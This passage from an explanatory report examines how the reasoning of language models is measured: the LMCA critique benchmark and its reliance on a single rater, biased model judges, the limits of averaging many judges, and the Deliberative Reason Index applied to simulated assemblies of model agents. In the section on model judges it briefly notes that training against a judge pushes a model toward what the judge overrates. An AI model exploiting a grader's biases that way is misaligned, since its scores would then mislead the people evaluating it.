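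The decision theory questions are close to saturated, so they no longer separate the best models well. If Opus 5 got nearly all of them right, as Claude Fable 5 did, they account for almost 20 of its 73.6 points. That would leave about 54 of the 71 points achievable in practice on the two harder parts. The total makes Opus 5 look slightly closer to the ceiling than it is on the questions without an answer key.

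Two of the index's authors work at Anthropic, whose model ranks first. Epoch AI takes its figures from the index's leaderboard, so its chart is not an independent check. The researchers share LMCA only on request, which makes models less likely to have memorised the ratings but also makes the ratings harder for outsiders to examine.

Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that extended reasoning brought little improvement. They measured how often a model put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the gap between the expert's ratings. Confusing a 0.45 with a 0.43 counts as an error of 0.02, and preferring Aunt Dahlia's bad critic to the good one counts as an error of about 1. GPT-5, the best model, had an average error of 0.080, against 0.173 for random ratings. Extended reasoning changed Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's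 from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't generalise to philosophy.

However, both versions of each model wrote an analysis before rating, so the comparison measures only the effect of additional reasoning. A later experiment in the blog post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that writing an analysis first, instead of rating immediately, lowered Claude Opus 4.8's ordering error from 0.065 to 0.050. Some reasoning therefore seems to help a strong model judge arguments, even though the 2025 models gained little from additional reasoning.

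### How much depends on one rater

Emery Cooper, LMCA's main rater, rated all but 16 of its 1,461 critiques. The dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have just one. For those critiques, the "average of the experts" is one person's opinion. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also uses LMCA with a single reference rater, scoring its models by how far their ratings are from that rater's on at most 747 critiques.

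The evidence on agreement uses a different score, a weighted distance between two sets of ratings. The overall rating has a weight of 0.5, the product of centrality and strength 0.2, clarity and correctness 0.1 each, and the other two dimensions 0.05 each. If the expert found the critique unintelligible, only clarity and the overall rating count. For the first Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4's scores were higher than Cooper's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its distance from Cooper was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

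Three other researchers rated some of the same critiques as Cooper without seeing the earlier ratings.

| Rater | Critiques in common | Rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, so the ratings reflect more than one person's taste. GPT-5 is now an old model, so the gap between people and the best models has probably narrowed.

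In a closer check, four to six people rated 52 critiques separately, then discussed their differences in meetings for seven or eight hours. Cooper and colleagues told them to change a rating only because of the arguments, not just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, the raters' scores differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 on average, and afterwards by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's scores differed by 0.169. The comparison favours the human raters, because each rater's own final ratings were part of that average.

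Carelessness explains much of the early disagreement. Cooper rechecked most of these ratings before hearing from the others, and this alone cut the distance to the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Many of the other differences came from reading a position or critique differently, and the group resolved nearly all of the large ones.

Three large disagreements remained after discussion. One was over a critique of the position that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic mix, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall ratings were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have allowed for this objection.

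The other position holds that poverty does not reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critique is that someone born without legs and someone whose legs the government removed at birth must be equally free. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. If Cooper had been the only rater, as for most of the dataset, a model that agreed with the other three would have lost points.

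Cooper and colleagues concede that different raters might have produced different results. The four people who rated all 52 critiques also co-wrote the dataset paper, so they may share assumptions about what makes an argument good. A high score on LMCA is good evidence that a model can recognise what these researchers consider a strong argument.

### Scoring moral reasoning

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) object to moral benchmarks that score a model on predicting people's verdicts. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would reproduce their common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Predicting moral verdicts may require just as little understanding. The researchers instead ask the model for five things: the morally relevant features of a case, how much each one matters, why it matters,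 an overall judgement, and any further information that would help.

In their first experiment, six models and a group of non-philosophers answered 12 cases from earlier publications. For each case, the researchers kept the best of four to six human answers and each model's first answer. Then 590 online participants compared pairs of answers on all five points. A Bradley–Terry model turned the comparisons into a score for each system. It predicts that a system scoring d higher than another wins a fraction 1/(1 + e^−d) of their comparisons.

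Four of the six models did significantly better than people at picking out relevant features, and four did significantly better at identifying missing information. Only one did significantly better at giving reasons for the features, and only one at reaching a clear conclusion. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five criteria. But GPT-4o's lead on relevant features, the largest of all, was only 0.33, which corresponds to winning about 58% of the comparisons.

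The participants' agreement is also weaker than it looks. On average, 72% chose the more popular answer in each comparison, but with about a dozen people per comparison, random choices would give an average majority of a little over 60%. The participants also had no training in ethics, so they may have preferred answers that were merely longer or better written.

The second experiment used new cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several of the models now did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features. Kilov and colleagues conclude that models skip the hardest part of the task in the usual cases, because the writer has already removed the irrelevant details. Models made a similar mistake in the script concordance tests, where they treated irrelevant medical facts as important. The models in the experiment were from 2024 and early 2025, so we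 can't infer much about current ones from the size of the drop, but comparing cases with and without irrelevant details is worthwhile in any benchmark of this kind.

Comparing pairs only shows which of two answers people prefer. A rubric can score an answer by itself, and it need not favour a verdict. An invented one for the street question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains how closing the street would affect people who can't walk far | 3 |
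| Acknowledges what the losing side would give up | 3 |
| Names a fact that would change the recommendation | 2 |
| Makes a recommendation that the council could carry out | 2 |
| Treats a rise or fall in trade as certain | −3 |

Two replies with opposite recommendations can both get all 10 points. A reply that meets the first four criteria but promises the shops more customers gets 7.

The criteria have to be acceptable to people with different moral views. "Chooses the option with the greatest total benefit" would suit a utilitarian, but it would penalise someone who thinks disabled residents have a right of access that no amount of benefit to others can outweigh. A builder can keep only the criteria that both would accept, but this may leave out the hardest part of the question. A builder can also tell the model which moral theory to use and grade how well it applies that theory. This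 tests a real skill, but not whether the model can decide what to do when the theories disagree. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reasoning from a moral principle to a verdict, but attributes a large share of the low scores to the required format and the framing of the task.

A list of criteria also rewards answers that mention everything. A model could earn most of the points above by writing one sentence on each topic, without seriously trying to weigh them. It would get no credit for a good point that the rubric's author had not thought of. LMCA handles this better because its raters judge how much damage an argument does instead of looking for particular points. But someone with the right expertise has to read every argument.

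### Whether models can do the rating

At 5 to 15 minutes each, rating 1,461 critiques takes one person between 120 and 365 hours. If the models being tested also write the arguments, each new model requires more ratings, so benchmark builders have a strong reason to use a model judge. Cooper and colleagues have tried this with LMCA by giving a judge the rubric and the rated critiques of a position, then asking it to rate a new critique written by another model. They report that the ratings are fairly accurate, but so far the index counts only a model's skill at judging arguments.

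A model that can recognise convincing arguments may still be a poor judge of reasoning, because a convincing argument can be a bad one. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) found that models were on par with people at this task. Asking about separate qualities is safer. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open-weight models against experts' comparisons of arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectic dimensions. With separate comparisons, researchers can see whether a model is scoring arguments on their rhetoric when asked about their logic.

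*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* shows how badly an untrained judge can rate weak arguments. The researchers had Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, rate LMCA critiques with a single digit. In one held-out set, they looked at the critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Untrained judge's average rating | Untrained judge's ratings of 0.9 or more |
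|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | 58 | 0.72 | 29% |
| Human-written | 42 | 0.62 | 10% |

The judge may have taken the fluent, confident style of model-written text as a sign of quality. But the way Cooper and colleagues built the dataset could also explain the gap. They generated many critiques with models and added some that their best judges disagreed on, along with some that those judges had rated highly, sometimes wrongly. Judges are therefore unusually likely to overrate the worthless model-written critiques in LMCA. The researchers think this selection was fairly weak, as nobody had chosen critiques to fool this particular model.

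The counts are also small, with about 17 critiques in the first group rated 0.9 or more and 4 in the second. The judge scored both groups far too high, which is perhaps the more important result. A bias toward model-written text can't explain the average of 0.62 for worthless human-written critiques.

After training on the expert's ratings, the judge gave none of these critiques 0.9 or more. Training closed about half of the gap between the original judge and Claude Opus 4.8 across five different splits of the data into training and test sets, mostly because the judge got better at recognising weak critiques. To check whether it had just learned to distrust certain wording, the researchers tested it on rewritten critiques, and it kept its advantage. Even the untrained judge gave rewritten critiques almost the same ratings as the originals, which is some evidence that exact wording wasn't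 the main cause of its mistakes.

A judge could still rely on features that survive rewriting, such as the number of points in a critique or how confident its tone is. A stronger test would be to insert a fatal error into a good critique, keep the style and length the same, and check whether the rating falls.

Training models against such a judge is riskier than using it to measure them. Rewarding a model for high ratings will push it toward whatever the judge overrates, and the researchers expect this to be a major problem. Skill at one kind of judging also doesn't guarantee skill at another. *NovBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging the novelty of academic papers, finds that models have a limited understanding of scientific novelty, and that models fine-tuned for such work often fail to follow instructions.

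### Why more judges add little

A benchmark builder who distrusts one model judge might use many and average their ratings. As with human raters, averaging helps only with mistakes that the judges don't share. If v is the variance of one judge's errors and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the average of k judges' errors is

v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

When ρ is 0.4, five judges have 52% of the error variance of one. Thirty-two judges still have 42%, and adding more can't bring it below 40%.

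Li and colleagues measured the effect with 32 models on the three tasks in ChaosNLI, the dataset with a hundred human answers per item. Each model chose one answer for each item, and the researchers compared the distribution of the 32 choices with the human distribution. They then asked how many randomly chosen people it would take to come equally close.

Suppose 60% of people choose the first answer to an item, 30% the second and 10% the third. One person's answer, used to estimate these shares, has an expected squared error of 1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1², or 0.54. With three people, the expected error is a third of that, or 0.18. If 30 of the 32 models choose the first answer and two choose the second, their shares are 94%, 6% and 0%. The squared error is also 0.18, so on this item the 32 models estimate the shares about as well as three people would. Most of the models choose the most popular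 answer, but only 6% choose a different one, compared with 40% of people.

Li and colleagues made this calculation over all the items in each task. The 32 models were worth 2.3 people on one task, 3.8 on another and 3.4 on the third. With an unlimited number of similar models, the projected values would rise only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Between 34% and 44% of the variation in the models' errors was common to the whole panel and remained after averaging. If the errors had been unrelated, only about 3% would have remained.

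How many people a panel of models is equivalent to depends on the panel's purpose. When Li and colleagues looked only at whether each model matched a single correct label, the 32 models were equivalent to about two independent votes. On a measure of how varied their errors were, they were equivalent to 4.2 to 6.5 people. But even models with varied errors can give a poor estimate of human opinion, because their average can still be far from people's answers.

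Combining a few models can still be worthwhile. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* reports that combining different models' predictions brought significant gains and beat human performance. The two results are compatible because most of the benefit comes from the first few judges.

Choosing judges that make different mistakes also helps. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models, whose judgments overlapped, and replaced at most two models in each. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and came closer to the human distribution in every case.

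These items are short inferences that people answer in seconds, so the same numbers may not apply to rating philosophical arguments. The formula still applies. If every available judge rates fluent nonsense too highly, the average rating from 32 judges will also be too high.

A modest number of human ratings can correct that kind of mistake. In one follow-up test, training the Qwen judge for longer, with ratings of only 262 critiques, reduced its ordering error from 0.111 to 0.053 on critiques it had not seen. But those ratings come from LMCA, so the judge has also learned whatever preferences LMCA's raters have.

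## Measuring deliberative reasoning with the Deliberative Reason Index

LMCA and similar benchmarks rate one argument at a time, but a town usually discusses a question like whether to close a street among many people before deciding. Political scientists have spent more than twenty years trying to measure how well groups deliberate. Some score what people say in the discussion, while others survey the participants and check whether their views of the issue fit the policies they want. Researchers now apply both kinds of measure to language models.

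### Scoring the talk

The best-known tool for scoring discussion is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI). *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) bases it on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it may affect accepts its consequences. A coder splits a debate into speeches and looks in each one for a demand, which is a proposal about what should or shouldn't happen. The coder then rates the speech on seven categories. Three are the speaker's respect for the groups affected, for other people's demands and for counterarguments. The other four are whether the speaker could talk without interruption, how fully they justified the demand, whether their reasons appealed to the common good and whether they looked for a compromise.

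The scale for justification has four levels. The examples here are invented.

| Score | What the speaker gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No reason | Close the street. |
| 1 | A reason with no link to the demand | Close the street. Think of the children. |
| 2 | One complete link | Close the street, because fewer cars would mean fewer injured children. |
| 3 | Two or more complete links | The same, and quieter pavements would bring the cafés more customers. |

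Coders check whether the reason supports the demand, but not whether it is true. Someone who made up an accident figure would score as well as someone who looked it up. Ignoring truth lets coders with different politics use the same scale, and they generally agree on the scores.

Hand coding is slow, so researchers have automated it. The best-known program for this is probably AQuA. Flechtner describes it as a set of small add-ons to a language model, trained and tested against human coding. It covers twenty features of a contribution, including justification, respect and sarcasm.

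A speech can score well on the Discourse Quality Index without changing anyone's reasoning. Suppose a councillor praises the shopkeepers' concern for their trade, gives two complete reasons for closing the street, mentions the town's poorest residents and offers to let delivery vans in before ten. This speech would score close to the maximum. But the councillor may have written it days earlier to win votes, and everyone may go home with the views they came with. Bächtiger (2022) concedes in *Discourse Quality Index* that a speaker with top marks could be engaging in "sophisticated cheap talk". The score also misses a resident who listens in silence and changes their mind.

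Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of their index because coders can't observe it. Other researchers later added codes for sincerity and for the soundness of arguments, and coders with different political views agreed on them about 80% of the time. This agreement is encouraging for soundness, but for sincerity it may only show that the coders formed the same impression of a speaker.

Scores on the categories also don't always rise together. Bächtiger reports that, across 29 parliamentary debates, sophisticated justification had a correlation of 0.61 with appeals to the common good but only 0.08 with respect for opponents' demands and arguments. Politicians who argue at length in public may be talking to their own voters. Among ordinary citizens at Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, the same qualities tended to occur together.

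Scores that rate what participants say are still useful for finding insults, interruptions and unsupported demands in a transcript. They are less informative about chatbots, which write polite, well-justified paragraphs on almost any subject. In Flechtner's experiments, groups of models scored about as well as people on AQuA.

### How the index works

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) uses surveys to calculate a Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). The index is based on the idea that two people should agree about policy to a similar degree as they agree in how they see the issue.

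One case is a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest. The twelve jurors rated statements about the issue, for instance that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs, or that the track mattered because it gave quick access to remote areas. They also ranked five options, ranging from paving the track to closing it and restoring the forest.

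The calculation has six steps:

1. Each person rates 20 to 40 statements taken from public debate. These ratings are the person's considerations.
2. Each person ranks a smaller set of policy options, usually fewer than ten. This ranking gives the person's preferences.
3. For each pair of people, calculate the rank correlation between their considerations, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.
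4. Do the same for their preferences.
5. Take the gap between the two correlations, ignoring its sign.
6. Average the gaps over all pairs, double the result and subtract it from 1.

For two rankings of n options without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Suppose a shopkeeper ranks five plans for the street 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a bus driver ranks the same plans 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. The differences are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so S is 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

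A group of three residents has three pairs:

| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper and bus driver | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Bus driver and parent | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Shopkeeper and parent | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The gaps add up to 0.9, so the group's DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.9, or 0.4.

The same formula gives each person a score if we average only the pairs that include that person. The bus driver scores 0.6, the shopkeeper 0.4 and the parent 0.2. The group's score is the average of the three.

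### Where the scale begins and ends

This formula, which Flechtner prints with a stated range of −1 to 1, can give scores below −1 because two correlations that each run from −1 to 1 can differ by as much as 2. Suppose five people agree on every consideration, but three of them rank the policies in one order and two in the reverse order. Six of the ten pairs then have a gap of 2, the average gap is 1.2, and the group scores −1.4.

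The problem goes back to the original method. In a chapter of the same handbook as Bächtiger's, Niemeyer and Veri plot each pair as a point on a graph, with agreement on considerations along one axis and agreement on preferences along the other. They measure how far each point is from the diagonal line on which the two are equal. This distance is the gap divided by √2. The index is then

DRI = (λ − 2D) ÷ λ

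where D is the average distance and λ is meant to be the largest average distance the group could have. In large groups they set λ at about 0.71, which turns the formula into 1 minus twice the average gap. But 0.71 is the distance for a gap of 1, as when two people agree on every consideration and their policy rankings are unrelated. If the rankings are opposites, the distance is twice as large.

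This matters little in a large group. If a hundred people agree on all considerations and split evenly between opposite rankings, only about half of the pairs are in opposite camps, and the score is −1.02. It matters more in small groups. Niemeyer and Veri also give a smaller λ of 0.47 for three people, which lowers the three residents' score from 0.4 to 0.1.

*deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) is a package that calculates the index with either an "original" or an "adjusted" formula. It uses the adjusted one by default, but the manual doesn't print the equation. Anyone who publishes a DRI score should therefore state the formula and the size of the group.

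A group that answered a survey of 30 statements at random would score above zero. The simple formula would give it a DRI of about 0.1 with five policy options and about 0.4 with ten. The score is higher with ten because correlations between longer random rankings are closer to 0, which makes the gaps smaller. A score of 0.35 could therefore be respectable with five options but worse than chance with ten.

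To address this, the package can shuffle the answers to break the link between people's considerations and their preferences, recalculate the index thousands of times, and report how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data. Researchers should publish that result along with the index.

### What earns a high score

People can disagree completely about policy and still score well. If the shopkeeper and the parent had a correlation of −0.6 on both considerations and preferences, the gap between the two correlations would be 0. Niemeyer and colleagues want the index to work this way because they don't regard consensus as the goal of deliberation. In their view, a group has reasoned well when its members share an understanding of which considerations matter and what follows from them, so that each can see why the others want something different.

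But the index only compares people with one another, so it doesn't measure whether a person's considerations support that person's preferences. The table shows the scores of some invented groups of five people.

| Group | DRI | Differences between members |
|---|---|---|
| Five identical people | 1 | None |
| Two camps with opposite considerations, each wanting the policies that suit its own | 1 | Large |
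| The same two camps, each wanting the policies that suit the other | 1 | Large |
| Five people with the same considerations, split 3–2 between opposite rankings | −1.4 | On policy only |

The first group gets a perfect score without any reasoning. Five copies of one model that always give the same answers would also score 1, even if they rated the rainforest as the most important consideration and then voted to pave the road. In the third group, the people who care most about safety want the street open, and the people who care most about access want it closed. The score would be the same if the two camps swapped preferences, because the swap leaves every correlation between pairs unchanged.

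The index can also penalize a good compromise. The shopkeeper and the parent have the largest gap of the three pairs because they see the issue differently but lean towards similar plans. The parent may have ranked the plans carelessly. It's also possible that a street open to vans in the morning and closed when school ends suits both of them for different reasons, which many people would call a success.

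To deal with groups whose members answer identically, Flechtner adds a separate measure of perspective diversity, the average distance between two members' survey answers over all pairs in the group. Researchers first standardize each survey item by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The distance between two people is then the square root of the sum of their squared differences on all items. This distance is 0 for people with identical answers and 6 for people who differ by one standard deviation on each of 36 items.

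Longer surveys give larger distances, so the measure can only compare groups that answered the same survey. Researchers also need to use the same standard deviation for all respondents on each item. If they standardized the models' answers by the models' own spread, models that barely differed could look as varied as the residents of a town.

A high DRI together with high diversity is better evidence of shared understanding than either alone, but it doesn't rule out the third group in the table. Someone still has to read the statements and policies and check that the connections between them make sense.

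### Nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues tested the DRI on 19 deliberative forums in Western countries, 17 made up of ordinary citizens and two of stakeholders. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19. Deliberation raised it by 0.113 on average, and its practical range is usually only 0 to 1.

The Bloomfield Track jury's score rose far more than most, from −0.07 to 0.49, though Niemeyer and Veri's chapter puts the starting score at −0.02. Before the discussion, the jurors already agreed on many considerations, such as the value of the forest and the reefs, but were divided over what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this division on campaigners on both sides, who had focused attention on a few misleading claims. The jurors' considerations changed fairly little, but their preferences shifted greatly, from most favouring an upgrade of the road to a strong majority wanting to close it.

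Preparing the participants to work as a group made the most difference. Niemeyer and colleagues rated the forums on a five-level scale of "group building". At the third level the organizers give the group its rules for discussion, at the fourth the participants write their own, and the fifth adds mindfulness exercises. Each step up the scale was associated with a rise of 0.076 in the index. An experiment in Uppsala supports this result. The index rose in two groups that deliberated, and rose more in the one with the fifth level of preparation. It did not change significantly in a control group that only filled in the surveys.

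More days of discussion did not raise the index, and participants' age, gender and education had little effect on it. Complex issues limited gains in the index unless the group had done a lot of group building. On the most complex issues, the forums with the greatest expected influence on policy did worse than those with the least, although organizers often assume that people deliberate better when their decision will count.

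Nineteen forums is a small sample for separating so many influences. Only the Uppsala experiment assigned different levels of group building, so in the other forums, organizers who took more care over it may also have run better forums in other ways. The survey data include only 387 of the 722 participants. The index can also rise because people leave. In one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics dropped out when they realized that their views would not prevail, and the group's reasoning score then improved.

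Conformity might also explain a rise in the index. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that pressure to agree on a policy would lower the index, because people would end up wanting the same thing without agreeing on the considerations. They concede that conformity on both would raise it. But the participants filled in the surveys in private, and the plots for the Uppsala groups show the two kinds of agreement moving closer together even for pairs who still disagreed. This is a reasonable answer for groups of people who keep some of their differences, but it is less reassuring for models, which may adopt each other's wording and conclusions together. Flechtner describes the index as robust to conformity and to the effect of information, which is a stronger claim than the original article makes, since Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that information alone can raise the index somewhat.

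The validation shows that the index responds to deliberation, and responds more when people prepare for the deliberation together. It doesn't show that groups with higher scores made better decisions, because nobody had an independent measure of decision quality. Niemeyer and colleagues suggest checking whether groups with a high DRI also score well on the Discourse Quality Index, but that would only compare one indirect measure with another.

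Scores from different forums are also hard to compare because each forum needs its own survey. Niemeyer and Veri warn that if statements are so vague that nearly everyone can connect them to the options, the score may be high before anyone has deliberated. Including irrelevant statements or leaving out a crucial one can make the score too low.

### 54 models and 526 people

Umbelino and Veri, who developed *deliberr*, gave such surveys to 54 language models in 2025. According to Flechtner, they compared the models' answers with those of 526 people who had taken part in 24 deliberations on 19 topics. The models scored 0.18 on average and the people 0.34. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 deliberations. They did consistently better than 23 of the models and about as well as the other 31.

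A single model has no DRI of its own, because the index is calculated from pairs. The natural solution is to use the individual version of the score. Researchers pair the model with each person in a group and average the gaps. If a model had gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 with the three residents, its average gap would be 0.4 and its score 0.2. A person's score is calculated the same way, using the other members of the group.

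In a small group, a model can therefore score higher than a person whose answers it copies. A model that copied the bus driver's answers would have a gap of 0 with the bus driver, 0.1 with the shopkeeper and 0.3 with the parent. It would score 0.73 and the bus driver 0.6, because the model is compared with someone who gave the same answers and the bus driver is not. This advantage almost disappears in a group of fifty.

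More importantly, the comparison favours people because they answered after days of briefing and discussion, while the models had no access to the discussions. Deliberation raised the index by 0.113 across the 19 forums, and the difference between people and models is 0.16. These figures come from different cases and perhaps different formulas, so we can't subtract one from the other, but lack of deliberation could plausibly explain a good part of the difference. It would be fairer to compare a model that has read neither the briefing nor the transcript with people's answers from before the discussion, and a model that has read both with their answers afterwards.

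"On a par" is also a weaker result than it may seem, because with 24 cases per model and large differences between cases, a model could be somewhat worse than people without a clear difference in the results. People scored unusually low in some of the cases where they were not ahead. Larger, newer and reasoning models did not systematically do better. All the models tested are at least a year old, so the averages may not hold for current ones.

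### Poor reasoning or different reasoning

A low score can mean that a model's preferences have little to do with its considerations, or that the model connects them sensibly but not in the way the group does. Veri and Niemeyer's *Triage Against the Machine* describes both kinds of shortfall in a test on the regulation of human genome editing. AI either failed to take all the relevant considerations into account, which is clearly a fault, or failed to anticipate how people connect considerations to policies, which may not be.

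Suppose a model shares the parent's concern for safety but expects that closing the main street would send traffic past the school. It ranks closure last, while the parent ranks it first. Their correlation might be 0.6 on considerations and −0.2 on preferences, which gives a gap of 0.8 and a score of −0.6 for the pair. The model's reasoning is good even if its prediction about traffic is wrong.

Adding a statement about the school to the survey would not help much, because every statement has the same weight. If two people rank 30 statements identically, except that one person moves the top statement to the bottom, their considerations still correlate at 0.81. That one statement could lead them to rank the policies in opposite orders, a correlation of -1, which leaves a gap of 1.81 between the two correlations.

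The main dispute is whether such a gap is a sign of bad reasoning. Niemeyer and colleagues think good deliberation takes all the relevant considerations into account, and the Bloomfield Track supports their view, because a few emotive claims had crowded out everything else there. But someone who believes disabled residents have an absolute right of access should let that one consideration settle the matter, and the index counts this as inconsistency unless the rest of the group thinks the same way.

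Scoring subgroups separately can help distinguish the two explanations. Niemeyer and Veri compared 43 people who called themselves climate sceptics with 59 who did not, before any of them deliberated. The sceptics scored 0.39 and the others 0.59, so Niemeyer and Veri concluded that the sceptics reasoned less well. If each group had scored well on its own but badly when combined, they would have concluded that the groups reasoned differently. The sceptics may have reasoned less well, but a survey that left out what mattered most to them would have produced the same result.

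The same comparison would be useful for models, because a group of models that scored well by itself but badly alongside people would probably be using a different logic from the people's. The models' views would need to vary, since models with nearly identical views score well automatically. One way to get this variety is to assign roles, which *deliberr* supports; its manual gives the example of a surfer who likes the ocean. But a model playing a surfer may connect considerations to policies to fit the role, which may differ from how it reasons without one.

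A more direct check is to ask the model which consideration decided its ranking, then have it rank the options again assuming that consideration is false. If a model ranked closure last because of the traffic past the school, it should rank closure higher when told that a new bypass will take that traffic.

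## How views change in discussion, among models and among people

Umbelino and Veri compared 54 models with people, but the models filled in their surveys alone. Citizens in an assembly also talk to one another, and they usually leave with more consistent views. Researchers have now run similar discussions among groups of models, and have measured how people's views change when they talk to a chatbot or when a model drafts a joint statement for them. In all these experiments, it is easy to record a change of view but much harder to show that the discussion caused it or that the new view is better.

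### Five models in a citizens' assembly

*Can LLMs deliberate?* introduces DelibSim, a simulated citizens' assembly that Flechtner used for the largest experiment of this kind. Each assembly has five agents, each a separate run of a model playing one participant.

1. Every agent fills in a Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) survey on the topic.
2. The agents discuss the topic for two rounds. They speak in random order and read everything said so far.
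3. Every agent sees the transcript and its own earlier answers, and fills in the survey again.

Some groups got a basic prompt that only told them to deliberate. Others got a longer "normative" prompt asking them to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. A third set answered the survey twice with no discussion in between. Flechtner used 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 model configurations. Nine of these used a single model, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, and two mixed models from different families. Each combination of condition, topic and configuration had five runs, for a total of 1,980.

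| | Groups of models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| Perspective diversity before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.26 | −1.21 |

The models' DRI and diversity figures come from the longer prompt. With the basic prompt, the gain in DRI was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

The models scored about as well on discussion quality as the people at Europolis, the source of the human score. The models' scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 against 0.43 for the people. Averaging could explain some of this difference, because each model score covers a whole discussion of ten contributions. If each human score covers a single speech, averaging ten of them would reduce the standard deviation from 0.43 to about 0.14.

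The models' gain in DRI is less certain than it looks in the table. A study that runs many tests will find some effects by luck, so researchers use methods such as the Holm correction to raise the p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.) The correction raised the p-value for the models' overall gain from 0.005 to 0.015, which most researchers would still accept, but the effects on individual topics were no longer statistically significant. When Flechtner estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 12 topics, the range for the models' overall gain was −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero. The range for people was 0.026 to 0.196. The models probably gained less than people did, but the two ranges overlap, and 12 topics are too few to be sure.

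The largest gain in DRI, about 0.24, came on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The DRI fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging policy in Uppsala. Flechtner suggests that discussion helps models when the link from considerations to policies is fairly clear, and fails when people dispute that link. That would matter a lot for ill-structured questions, but Flechtner treats the results for single topics as only suggestive.

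The diversity figures depend partly on the study's design. Flechtner set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero so that others could reproduce the results. At that setting, five copies of one model with the same prompt will give nearly the same answers. A higher temperature would have varied the answers more, but random variation is a poor substitute for different views. The mixed-family groups are a better test, and their diversity followed the same pattern, starting at about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

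The rise of 0.26 is weak evidence that discussion drives models apart. The five agents started with nearly the same views, so almost any change would move them apart, and the second survey told them to update their answers. A group with nearly identical answers also tends to start with a high DRI, which leaves less room for a gain. The discussions were also short, with no briefing or experts, although more days of discussion did not raise the DRI in the human forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied.

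The transcripts support Flechtner's broader conclusion. The agents acknowledged one another and built elaborate policy proposals together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to differ, they were usually developing separate parts of the same view.

### Giving the models different views

The models may have agreed only because they all had the same instructions. Flechtner tested this in a pilot with 60 runs across three topics and two models. For each topic, an algorithm sorted the real participants into five clusters by how they had rated the considerations. A model then turned each cluster's five most distinctive ratings into a short description of a viewpoint, without mentioning age, job or any other personal detail. Flechtner accepted a description only if a second model could recover at least three of the five ratings from it. Every group of five agents got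 all five viewpoints.

| | Agents with assigned viewpoints | People |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective diversity before discussion | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in DRI | −0.058 | +0.099 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Change in agreement on preferences | −0.008 | +0.104 |

The groups now started with more diversity than people did, but their DRI did not improve. It fell by 0.058, which is well within what chance could produce. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people moved on both, and slightly more on the policies. Flechtner concludes that the models tended to adjust their considerations to fit their preferences, the reverse of what people do.

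A simpler explanation is that the agents followed their instructions. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to adopt its viewpoint consistently in both the survey and the discussion, and a description that listed the policies that viewpoint would support. An agent that followed these instructions would keep its policy ranking and could change its views only on the considerations that its description left out, which was most of them.

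The groups also exaggerated the disagreement among the real participants. On a topic about energy, the clusters contained 14, 10, 2, 2 and 1 of the 29 participants. Three of the five agents therefore represented only five people, which helps explain why diversity exceeded the human figure. A better design would draw agents in proportion to cluster size and tell them they may change their minds.

### Whether the models influence one another

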